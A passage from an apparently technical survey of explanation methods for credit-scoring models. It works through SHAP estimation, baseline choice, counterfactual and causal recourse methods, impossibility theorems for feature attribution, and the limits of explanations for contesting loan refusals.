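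Another solution is to sample random orders and average the contributions. The estimate is right on average, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Pairing each order with its reverse makes better use of the same computing time. In the loan example, one order gives debt −40 and the reverse gives −10, so a single pair gives the exact answer of −25. One pair is enough for any model whose features interact only two at a time. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves why pairing helps more generally. Any value function is the sum of two parts. One part is the same for a set of features and its complement (all the other features), while the second part changes sign between them. Shapley values depend only on the part that changes sign, and pairing removes the other part.

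KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the calculation into a regression like LIME's. A set containing |S| of the *d* features receives this weight:

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

*C*(*d*, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fitted model to match both the baseline score and the applicant's score. In the loan example, the model must predict 90 for the empty set and 40 for the full set, and come as close as possible to 50 when only debt or only payment record has changed. The best fit gives each feature −25 and predicts 65 in both of those cases, which is 15 too high. If the regression covers every set, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, however poorly the linear model fits the sets between the empty and full ones.

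In practice KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the sets, and the resulting errors can be large. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compared KernelSHAP's estimates with near-exact values for programs that classify texts. The median error was between 10% and 43% of the text's largest attribution, depending on the collection of texts. An error of that size could change which words appear to matter most. Each explanation took between 3 and 20 seconds.

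TreeSHAP calculates attributions for models made of decision trees without sampling. Attributions are linear, so it can calculate them for each tree separately and add them up. Only a few features affect any route through a tree, so the algorithm does not have to examine every set of features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), reports that the number of steps grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of end points per tree and the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 16 end points each and a depth of 4, this comes to about 256,000 steps, whether the model has 20 features or 652.

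Some systems need explanations within milliseconds. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, trained a second model to predict the attributions in one step. This is fast, but the explanation is then a prediction with its own errors.

### Choosing a baseline

More computing time reduces sampling error, but it cannot determine which reference person to compare the applicant with. The refused applicant's attributions change completely with that choice, even though each reference person in the following table would have received the loan.

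| Reference applicant | Score | Debt | Payment record | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, clean record, income 20 | 90 | −25 | −25 | 0 |
| Low debt, blemished record, income 40 | 70 | −10 | 0 | −20 |
| High debt, blemished record, income 50 | 70 | 0 | 0 | −30 |

All three rows are correct, so a lender could truthfully tell the applicant either that income contributed nothing to the gap or that it accounted for all of it.

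Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image for a program that recognises objects. A credit application has no obvious equivalent, since an income of zero is itself a strong reason for refusal. SHAP software usually averages over a background sample of real records instead. But *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that a different background distribution defines a different set of correct Shapley values. Two lenders with identical models could therefore report different reasons if they used different background samples, even with unlimited computing time.

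Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of comparison group matters. They built five simulated credit data sets, trained a model on each and explained 400 refusals per set. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 randomly chosen applicants who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 narrowly passing applicants whom the model treated as most similar. The leading reason changed for 32% of the refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the random comparison group, changed it for only about 7%.

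One simulated applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The random group also used 53% of their limits on average, but only about half had ever been 30 days late, so late payment was the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so revolving credit became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. Both groups consist of applicants who narrowly passed. The CFPB accepts comparisons with such applicants for adverse action notices, so following its guidance would not settle which reason to give first.

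### Filling in absent features

When the baseline is a single reference applicant, the features outside a set take that person's values. With a whole population as the baseline, the software has two main ways to choose those values. Independent filling, also called interventional or marginal, draws them from the population without regard to the features already in the set. Conditional filling draws them only from people who match the applicant whose decision is being explained on the features in the set. The two methods give the same results if the features are statistically independent, which is rare in financial data.

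Suppose a second lender ignores debt and uses the score 40 + 50b. Half its applicants have low debt and a clean record, and the other half have high debt and a blemished record. The average score is 65. An applicant from the second group scores 40, so the attributions must sum to −25.

Under independent filling, payment record receives the full −25 and debt receives 0. Under conditional filling, high debt implies a blemished payment record, so knowing the applicant's debt alone lowers the expected score to 40. Knowing the payment record alone has the same effect, so each feature receives −12.5, even though the lender's model does not use debt.

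*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes this as a choice between explaining the model and explaining the data, and argues that neither is right in general. It tested independent and conditional filling on a model of loan defaults, measuring how far applicants could reduce their predicted risk if they set a feature to its average value, and favoured independent filling for explaining the model itself. An adverse action notice seems to call for an explanation of the model, because Regulation B requires the factors that the lender actually scored, and this lender did not score debt. Conditional filling may be more useful to an investigator who wants to know what one feature reveals about another. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that choosing to explain the model is already a value judgment.

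Independent filling also has a drawback. To explain the second lender's refusals, the software must score people with high debt and a clean record, although the lender has never had such an applicant. This is harmless for a formula this simple, but a complex model may give arbitrary results for combinations absent from its training data, and those results affect the attributions. *shapr* warns that this can produce misleading conclusions when features depend strongly on each other.

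Conditional filling avoids such combinations but requires estimating how the features depend on one another. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that the results are highly sensitive to sparse data. If only one person in the records earns exactly 31,407, for example, that income identifies the person and reveals every other feature. Income could then receive a large attribution even if the model barely uses it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates the dependencies between features with models already trained on many other tables of data, but the explanation then depends on a second model's accuracy.

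Lundberg and Lee's original paper defines SHAP values by conditional expectation, then assumes that the features are independent to make the values easier to compute. KernelSHAP software still uses independent filling by default, while TreeSHAP offers both independent and approximate conditional filling. For tabular data such as credit records, Sarpong and Commey recommend using TreeSHAP with independent filling by default and discussing conditional values where features are closely linked. They also ask anyone who publishes attributions to state the baseline, the method of filling in absent features and the number of samples.

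## How counterfactual explanations are calculated

Wachter and colleagues proposed calculating a counterfactual explanation by searching for the smallest change to an applicant's data that would lead to the desired outcome. In their example, a bank tells someone earning £30,000 that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The bank can find that figure without interpreting the model's internal workings, but it needs enough access to the model to run the search.

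### Searching for the smallest change

Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the applicant's data instead. They use this objective:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The applicant's actual data are *x*, the changed data are *x′*, the model is *f* and the target score is *y′*. The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and the second is the distance between *x* and *x′*. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. The software finds the best *x′* for a small λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to the target.

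Suppose that only income can change in the loan example, and that 10 thousand of income counts as one unit of distance. With λ at 0.01, the search stops at an income of 45 thousand, because moving further would increase the distance more than it would reduce the penalty. With λ at 0.1 it stops at 49.5 thousand, and with λ at 1 it stops at 49.95 thousand, just short of the 50 thousand that the applicant needs.

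The search follows the gradient, as training usually does. It can get stuck at an answer that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. Models made of decision trees have no useful gradient. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) lists other search methods, including genetic algorithms and logic solvers that guarantee the closest answer.

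The squared penalty also applies to scores above the target. Low debt and a clean record would give the applicant 90 points, 20 more than necessary. The applicant would score exactly 70 only if their income also fell to zero. Many later methods avoid this problem by requiring only that the outcome changes.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's typical spread:

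d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, which is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. A change of 5,000 in income then counts for little if incomes vary widely. Adding absolute changes also tends to produce answers that alter only a few features and are therefore easier to communicate.

### How the distance determines the answer

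The refused applicant has high debt, a blemished record and an income of 20. Any of these changes would be enough for approval:

- low debt and a clean record (score 90)
- an income of 50 (score 70)
- low debt and an income of 40 (score 70)
- a clean record and an income of 40 (score 70)

To choose between them, the lender must decide how much a change in debt or payment record counts compared with a change in income. The median absolute deviation of a yes/no feature is zero when more than half of applicants share the same value, and the formula would then divide by zero, so the lender needs another rule for those two features. The table shows the distances to the first three answers under different choices.

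| Spread of income | Distance for debt | Distance for record | Low debt, clean record | Income of 50 | Low debt, income of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Each row has a different closest answer. The first lender would tell the applicant to pay off the debt and clear the record, the second to earn 50, and the third to pay off the debt and earn 40. All three lenders use the same model, and each could truthfully claim to have given the smallest change.

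How the lender combines the changes also matters. If the second lender squared each scaled change before adding them, the distances would be 2, 2.25 and 2, and the income of 50 would go from the closest of the three answers to the farthest. Another common choice is Gower's distance, which *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) uses to compare the recourse available to different groups. It divides a change in income by the range of incomes in the data, so even the largest possible change in income counts for no more than one yes/no change. With that measure, the lender would always tell this applicant to earn 50.

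Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The network predicted an above-average result for a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. The researchers asked what would have led to an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the counterfactual had an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade average of −1.6. With the median absolute deviation, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

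### Useful and realistic answers

A single counterfactual may not help the person who receives it, as when an applicant with a fixed salary is told that a higher income would have brought approval. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) addresses this with DiCE, a method that searches for several counterfactuals at once. Its objective adds up the penalties and distances for all of them, then subtracts a term that grows as they become less alike.

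For two answers, the diversity term is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², where *D* is the distance between them. With the first lender's distances, incomes of 50 and 51 are 0.1 apart, so their diversity is 0.17. An income of 50 is 5 away from the combination of low debt and a clean record, so that pair's diversity is 0.97. DiCE therefore favours the second pair, unless its extra distance from the applicant outweighs the gain in diversity. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) still uses DiCE as a standard method for comparison.

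A diverse set of explanations can still include impossible advice, such as becoming younger. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) replaces the distance with a cost and limits the search to permitted actions. For a model that adds up weighted features, a solver can find the lowest-cost permitted change that would reverse the decision, or prove that none exists. One of the paper's cost measures depends on how many people already do better than the applicant. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile halves the share of people above, so it has the same cost as moving from the 50th to the 75th. In the loan example, a lender might rule out changes to the payment record because missed payments stay on file for years. The remaining answers would be an income of 50, or low debt with an income of 40.

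Even changes that are possible individually can together describe a person who does not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. The same kind of search, applied to photographs, can change a model's output through alterations that people can barely see. *FACE* (2019), by Poyiadzi and colleagues, limits the search to realistic cases. It links similar records in the training data into a network and finds the shortest path from the applicant to someone the model would approve, favouring links through parts of the data with many similar people. The advice then leads to a real person's situation through other plausible ones.

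That person's situation may still be out of the applicant's reach. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) points out that data density shows only that somebody could have these characteristics, not that this applicant could acquire them. If the model uses ethnicity, the densest regions of the data may also reflect the majority's circumstances and lead to worse advice for minorities.

### When one change causes another

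The methods above assume that a person can change one feature without affecting the others. Karimi and colleagues argue that this can make advice needlessly demanding or wrong. In their hypothetical example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

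But suppose people save 30% of their salary. A structural causal model, a set of equations for how features affect one another, can then predict the result of a raise in three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of the balance comes from something else.
2. Apply the action, here a raise of $10,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The balance becomes 30% of $85,000 plus $2,500, which is $28,000.

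The new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, less than half the raise in the plain counterfactual. The effects of a change can also work against the person. In another of their examples, farmers move a rice paddy uphill to improve the yield, but the higher site is colder, so the yield may not improve.

Causal recourse searches for the easiest action, taking into account its effects on other features. It distinguishes features that people can change directly from those that change only as a result of other changes. For example, people cannot set their own credit score, but paying off a debt may raise it.

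Karimi and colleagues tested the causal method on 50 refused applicants in a German credit data set. Actions taken from plain counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the causal method's with one type of model and 65% more with another. Under one plain counterfactual, a 32-year-old man would have to wait six years. Under the causal method, he would have to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. These reductions in effort depend on the causal equations, which the researchers estimated by fitting straight lines to the data. If the equations are wrong, the applicant may follow the easier advice and still be refused.

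Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because they considered accurate ones very hard to build and explain to the public, and unnecessary for someone who only wants to check the data for errors. This reasoning is weaker when a lender presents a counterfactual explanation as advice.

### When the model changes

Advice takes time to follow, and lenders regularly retrain their models on new data. An applicant who raises their income to exactly 50 will fall short if the threshold has risen by then. Searching for the smallest change increases this risk because it gives people targets just over the current threshold.

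Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for advice that survives the worst change within a chosen range:

min over x″, max over δ:  ℓ(f_δ(x″), 1) + λ c(x, x″)

The changed model is *f*_δ, the loss ℓ is large when that model would refuse the applicant, and *c* measures the effort of following the advice. The software repeatedly finds the permitted change to the model under which the current advice works worst, then adjusts the advice to work under that change.

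For the second lender in the table, the closest answer is an income of 50. If the threshold might rise to 75, the robust answer is an income of 55, at a distance of 1.75. If it might rise to 85, the income needed is 65, at a distance of 2.25. Low debt and a clean record then become the better advice, because they give 90 points at a distance of 2. A wider margin usually requires more effort from the applicant, and the extra effort is wasted if the model stays the same. In one test on small business loans, 98% of the robust advice still worked after retraining, compared with 31% of plain counterfactuals.

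Even without new data, a lender could replace its model with an equally accurate one that produces a different decision for this applicant. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for advice that works for all models of nearly the same accuracy, using a simplified mathematical description of that set. Both methods need a limit on how far the model may change. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba, 2026) found that when a model updates continuously, even robust advice can stop working without anyone noticing. The paper proposes repairing the advice as the model changes. This keeps the advice valid, but the applicant may receive new instructions after months of following the old ones.

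### Raising the score without lowering the risk

An applicant might pay off a bank debt with money borrowed from a relative. The credit file would show low debt and the score would rise, but the applicant would owe as much as before. Causal recourse does not rule this out, because it still looks for actions that would lead the model to approve the applicant.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) compares such advice to fooling the predictor. Its method looks for the easiest action that is likely to make the applicant truly qualified, for example someone who will repay the loan. If the model is accurate, approval should usually follow. To find that action, the lender needs to know what causes repayment, as well as what predicts it.

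The distinction also affects whether advice keeps working. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), König, Fokkema and colleagues imagine a company that uses a model to screen software engineers by their degrees and their activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. A master's degree teaches skills, but applicants can fake activity with a tool that makes daily changes automatically. If the company recommends more activity and many people comply, activity stops indicating skill. The retrained model then gives it no weight and rejects the people who followed the advice.

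In a test based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed plain counterfactual or causal advice fell by nearly 80% after the model was retrained. The rate did not fall for people who had followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had set up the test so that changing a symptom of ability was easier than changing a cause, which is why the first two methods recommended changing the symptom. The size of the fall is therefore weak evidence of how often such falls happen in practice.

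Good advice can also fail when the model is retrained. In another of their examples, the refused applicants tend to lack an unmeasured quality, such as the ability to work independently. Once many of them earn a degree, degree holders become less qualified on average, and the retrained model may reject them. König and colleagues prove that a company can avoid this by using only causes of ability in its model, though the model may then predict less accurately.

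Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, design the model and the advice together. They predict how applicants will respond, retrain the model on the predicted data and repeat until the model stops changing. In tests on credit data, the advantage over ordinary training grew as applicants responded more strongly. But on one of the two data sets, the model kept changing under full retraining when applicants responded strongly. The method also assumes the lender knows how the features affect one another and the outcome.

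### Hidden assumptions and the lender's discretion

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that these explanations involve far more judgment than their mathematical form suggests. They make the same criticism of US adverse action notices, which also select only a few features.

They identify four assumptions. The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. Someone told to earn more might take a better-paid job, but this resets their length of employment, which the model may also count. The second is that the training data can show which changes are comparable. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, but neither figure reflects how much effort each change would take for a particular person. The third is that a credit decision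 can be separated from the rest of someone's life. Advice to stay in a job is bad for someone who needs another employer's health insurance.

The fourth assumption is that the model is stable, has only two outcomes, and always gives a better result the further an applicant moves in the recommended direction. A model might score people with two to four years in a job above those with five, so an applicant who stays longer to improve their chances could overshoot. Lenders also set interest rates, so a borrower might learn how to qualify for an expensive loan but not how to get a cheap one.

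These gaps leave the lender with choices, which it may make in its own interest, for example by steering applicants towards the interest rate that earns it the most. Limiting the search to changeable features can also conceal discrimination, as in Huang and Grote's example of the job applicant Kenji. In the law school data, the final counterfactuals for both Black students included being white, and a rule against suggesting a change of race would have left only advice about exam scores.

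Researchers have answered some of these objections. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) asks people which changes they would find hard. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) instead chooses a set of suggestions that is likely to include an easy one, without knowing which changes the person would find hard. Barocas and colleagues see problems with both approaches. Closely tailored advice requires collecting private information about health, family and plans, while offering many suggestions may reveal enough for outsiders to reconstruct the model. Lenders that want to protect trade secrets would resist offering that many.

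*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes telling people where the advice holds. An applicant may assume that a recommended rise in savings will still be enough when she is two years older. An explanation card would show her, for example, that about $10,000 of extra savings is enough for people with salaries of $45,000 to $55,000 and balances below $5,000. The card accounts for changes in the applicant's circumstances, but a new model could still make it obsolete.

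According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues answer that problem by proposing that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the model had changed in the meantime, so the lender would bear the risk of retraining. The lender would also have to approve people who had raised their scores without becoming safer borrowers, which would give it a reason to recommend only changes that make them safer.

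Barocas and colleagues want research into what people do with such advice, and suggest a legal duty to give it in the applicant's best interests. They say lenders should at least disclose how they generate their explanations. In the loan example, that would include how much weight debt, payment record and income each have in the distance calculation, since those weights determine which of the four answers the applicant receives.

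## What mathematics and logic show about these explanations

A lender can correct some faults in an explanation by choosing a better baseline or distance, but not all of them. Researchers have proved that for many models, certain kinds of explanation cannot have all the properties that users commonly expect. Even an accurate explanation of a decision does not by itself show that the decision was wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to contest a refusal.

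### Predicting the effect of a change

An applicant who reads "income: −30" will probably conclude that a higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined when such conclusions are safe. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity here means that if a model's features do not interact, each feature gets the same attribution as it would in a model that used only that feature.

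They treat the applicant's conclusion as a hypothesis test. The default hypothesis might be that the score rises with income near the applicant's current income, and the alternative that it falls. The applicant sees only the attribution and decides whether to reject the default. Specificity is the probability of keeping the default when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models the lender might be using. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects the default 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. For any such guesser the two add up to 1, and the theorem shows that relying on the attribution cannot guarantee anything better:

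specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary within some range around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside that range. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in any given way close to the applicant and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

A score that depends only on income illustrates the proof. The applicant earns 20 thousand and scores 40, and the reference applicant earns 50 thousand and scores 70. Completeness requires an attribution to income of 40 − 70 = −30 for every model that gives these two scores, including all three in the table.

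| Model | Scores near an income of 20 | Scores from there to 50 | Effect of a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rise by 1 point per thousand | Keep rising at the same rate | Higher score |
| B | Fall by 1 point per thousand | Turn and rise to 70 | Lower score |
| C | Stay at 40 | Stay at 40 until 45, then rise to 70 | None |

An applicant who knows only the attribution cannot tell whether the lender uses A, B or C. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every attribution and every kind of local behaviour, some model has both, even when there are many features. The plain gradient at the applicant's income is 1, −1 or 0, so it distinguishes the three models. But the gradient is reliable only for changes small enough to stay on the same part of the curve.

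One awkward model is enough to prove a worst-case theorem, so the result doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves in one very simple family. They also ran experiments on eight standard data sets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each and calculated attributions for 20 cases. Then they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the networks' responses with what a user would infer from the attributions.

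The researchers asked whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. On both questions, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to random guessing on the images. The researchers suspect that the networks for tables were simple enough for a gradient to remain a good guide over the whole range of changes.

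These questions favour local methods, because SHAP compares the applicant with a population that may be very different from them. But people do use SHAP to answer such questions. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival. A more serious limit is that the experiments used small networks for tabular data and tested no models built from decision trees, which many lenders use.

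Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether it responds to a feature, a user can try random values within a distance δ and check whether any of them changes the output by more than ε. This never produces a false alarm. If the output cannot change by more than *L* per unit of the feature, the sensitivity after *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, a 5% change in the feature, and a 1% change in the output, five tries give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten features, the paper gives roughly 20,000 tries for a sensitivity above 90%. An applicant with one specific question, such as whether an income of 50 would be enough, needs only one try.

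### Advice that is both useful and stable

Counterfactual explanations do not satisfy completeness, so this theorem does not cover them. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved a different result that does cover them. It concerns two reasonable demands on an explanation. The explanation should point towards a change that the person can make and that would help enough. It should also change gradually as the applicant's data change, so that almost identical people receive similar advice. For some models, no method that gives each person a single answer can meet both demands.

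Suppose a lender approves loans of up to £8,000 under one scheme and loans of at least £12,000 under another, and refuses everything in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by up to £3,000. Refused applicants who ask for less than £9,000 can succeed only by borrowing less, and those who ask for more than £11,000 only by borrowing more. Between £9,000 and £11,000, either change works. If the recommended change moved gradually from a reduction to an increase as the requested amount rose, it would have to be zero at some amount in that middle range. An applicant asking for that amount would receive no advice, even though two changes would work.

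The closest counterfactual avoids this by changing abruptly. Someone who asks for £9,900 should borrow £1,900 less, and someone who asks for £10,100 should borrow £1,900 more. Only a request for exactly £10,000 produces a tie, but people who ask for slightly less than that get the opposite advice from people who ask for slightly more.

The proof uses the same reasoning, and Fokkema and colleagues show that even a curve as simple as *x*² causes the problem. They also give an example based on one author's failed attempts to get a Dutch railway card. A program rejects a profile picture if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected picture, SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods all produced a uniform map of the image, which didn't show that a darker background would solve the problem. When advice can't be both useful and stable, the researchers would put usefulness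 first.

### Ranking features that carry similar information

An explanation can also change when the lender retrains its model, even if the applicant's data stay the same. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied strongly correlated features, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio. Two training runs on the same data can produce equally good models, one relying more on income and the other on the debt-to-income ratio.

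A ranking of features by importance is faithful if it agrees with the attributions of the model it describes, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it puts one feature ahead of the other in every pair. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom for attributions.) No ranking can have all three properties if one retrained model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of these features ahead of the other, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income ahead for both models, so it is not faithful to the model that relies more on the debt ratio.

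Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Their formulas for the size of the effect are less reliable than the theorem. For models that build decision trees one after another, the formulas predicted that when two features had a correlation of 0.9, the dominant one would appear in 5.3 times as many branches as the other. The measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

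The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the attributions, so that features with equal influence come out tied. The averaged ranking is stable, but it describes how such models generally behave and may not match the model that refused the applicant. This would be a problem for a US lender, which has to give the factors it actually scored. The theorem concerns importance averaged over many people, but the same reasoning applies to one applicant's attributions if retrained models rank them differently.

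### Relevant features with an attribution of zero

Even when calculated exactly for a single model, Shapley values can conflict with a plain reading of what determined the outcome. *Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) uses a definition of relevance from logic. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one set of facts that guarantees the outcome whatever the other features are, and from which no fact can be dropped without losing that guarantee. In the paper's main example, a college's model predicts the same extracurricular activity for every honours student, whatever their subject or home area. Honours status is therefore the only relevant feature, but its Shapley value is zero, while subject and home area have nonzero values.

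Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a smaller example with two yes/no features, which works as an invented loan score that needs 65 points for approval:

| Existing customer | Collateral | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 |
| No | Yes | 70 |
| Yes | No | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | 60 |

An existing customer with collateral scores 60, and the lender refuses the loan. Collateral does not change an existing customer's score, but the same person would have received the loan as a new customer. The baseline is the average of all four rows, 55. Knowing only that the applicant is an existing customer raises the expected score to 60, and knowing only that the applicant has collateral raises it to 65. The Shapley value of being an existing customer is half of [(60 − 55) + (60 − 65)], which is 0. The Shapley value of having collateral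 is half of [(65 − 55) + (60 − 60)], which is 5.

The misleading order does not depend on these exact numbers, although the zero does. If new customers with collateral scored 72 instead of 70, the values would be −0.75 and 5.25.

A defender of SHAP can fairly reply that these values correctly show something else, which is how the applicant's features account for the difference between the applicant's score and an average score. That average includes the 30 points of new customers without collateral, who differ from the applicant in both respects. But an applicant who reads the attributions as the reasons for the refusal will still draw the wrong conclusion.

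How often this happens depends on how strictly one defines the conflict. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes/no function of four yes/no features. The most common type of mismatch occurred in more than 99% of them, but none showed the complete reversal, in which every relevant feature receives zero and every irrelevant one receives a nonzero value. Létoffé and colleagues later proved that misleading values also occur in yes/no models of any size, and in models whose output is a number that changes smoothly.

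### How far these results reach

A lender can avoid some of these problems by using a simpler model. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, every method that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recovers the effect of a change exactly. Advice can then be both useful and stable if the applicant is free to change every feature. More generally, Fokkema and colleagues prove that the closest counterfactual changes gradually if the set of approved applications is convex, meaning that any mixture of two approved applications would also be approved. The set is not convex for the lender with two loan schemes, which approves £8,000 and £12,000 but not £10,000.

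The ranking of correlated features can still be unstable even with a simpler model. Caraker and colleagues give the example of Lasso, a method that builds a weighted sum from only some of the features. It keeps one feature from a correlated group and drops the others, and a different training run may keep a different one.

Some lenders require their models to be monotonic, so that, for example, a higher income can never lower the score. This rules out model B in the income example. But A and C are both monotonic and have the same attribution, so an applicant still would not know whether a small raise would help.

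Monotonicity also does not prevent sudden changes in advice. The loan model from the earlier sections is monotonic. If a difference of 20 thousand in income counts as much as a change in debt or payment record, the advice to an applicant with high debt and a blemished record changes at an income of 10 thousand. For an applicant just above that income, the smallest change that leads to approval is raising income to 50 thousand. For one just below it, the smallest change is to low debt and a clean record.

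Giving several answers solves more of the stability problem. The lender with two schemes could tell everyone near £10,000 both how much less and how much more to borrow, and both figures would change gradually with the amount requested. Grouping correlated features also avoids the conflict that Caraker and colleagues describe, because the ranking no longer has to put one correlated feature ahead of another. Grouping does not avoid the first theorem, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of features.

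### What makes a decision wrong

A person who contests a refusal has to show that the decision was wrong, and even a perfect description of the model may not be enough to show this. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out the logical difference between recourse and contestation. In recourse, a loan refusal counts as correct, so good advice should change both the applicant's ability to repay and the decision. In contestation, the applicant claims that they would have repaid, so only the decision has to change.

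A decision can be correct in two senses, both based on the lender's own aims. It is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact the lender cares about, such as whether this applicant would repay. The lender cannot know that in advance, so it sets a threshold for the probability of repayment. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it follows from applying that threshold to the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's features.

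Suppose a bank lends only when the probability of repayment is above 80%, and it refuses an applicant because its model estimates 75%. If 85% of people with the applicant's features repay, the refusal is epistemically wrong, even if this applicant would have defaulted. If only 70% of people with those features repay, the refusal is epistemically correct, but it is still normatively wrong for the 70% who would have repaid.

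Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker kinds of error. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model would make an epistemically wrong decision about someone similar to the applicant. The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate is wrong for someone similar, whether or not this affects any decision. Almost every model makes such errors, so finding one near the applicant does not justify reversing the refusal.

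### Why explanations reveal only nearby errors

An applicant who combines an explanation with common sense can sometimes tell that a model made a mistake, but may not be able to tell which decision was wrong. One refused applicant in a German credit data set had asked for a loan of 1,344, and the closest counterfactual that the model would approve was a loan of 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 more should lead to approval. If two such similar requests deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was correct.

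Freiesleben and colleagues chose this case because it had the closest counterfactual of all the refusals. The model was poor. Its accuracy was 68%, while approving everyone would have been right for 70% of the people in the data. The logical point does not depend on the model's quality, because even a good model has to approve some people and refuse others who are similar.

LIME can reveal that a model's score moves in the wrong direction, such as falling as income rises. In one of the paper's mathematical examples, the true probability of success rises from 55% to 65% near the person, while the model's estimate falls from 90% to 70%. LIME correctly shows that the estimate falls when it should rise. But both the true probability and the estimate stay above the 50% threshold, so the model still makes the right decision about everyone in that range.

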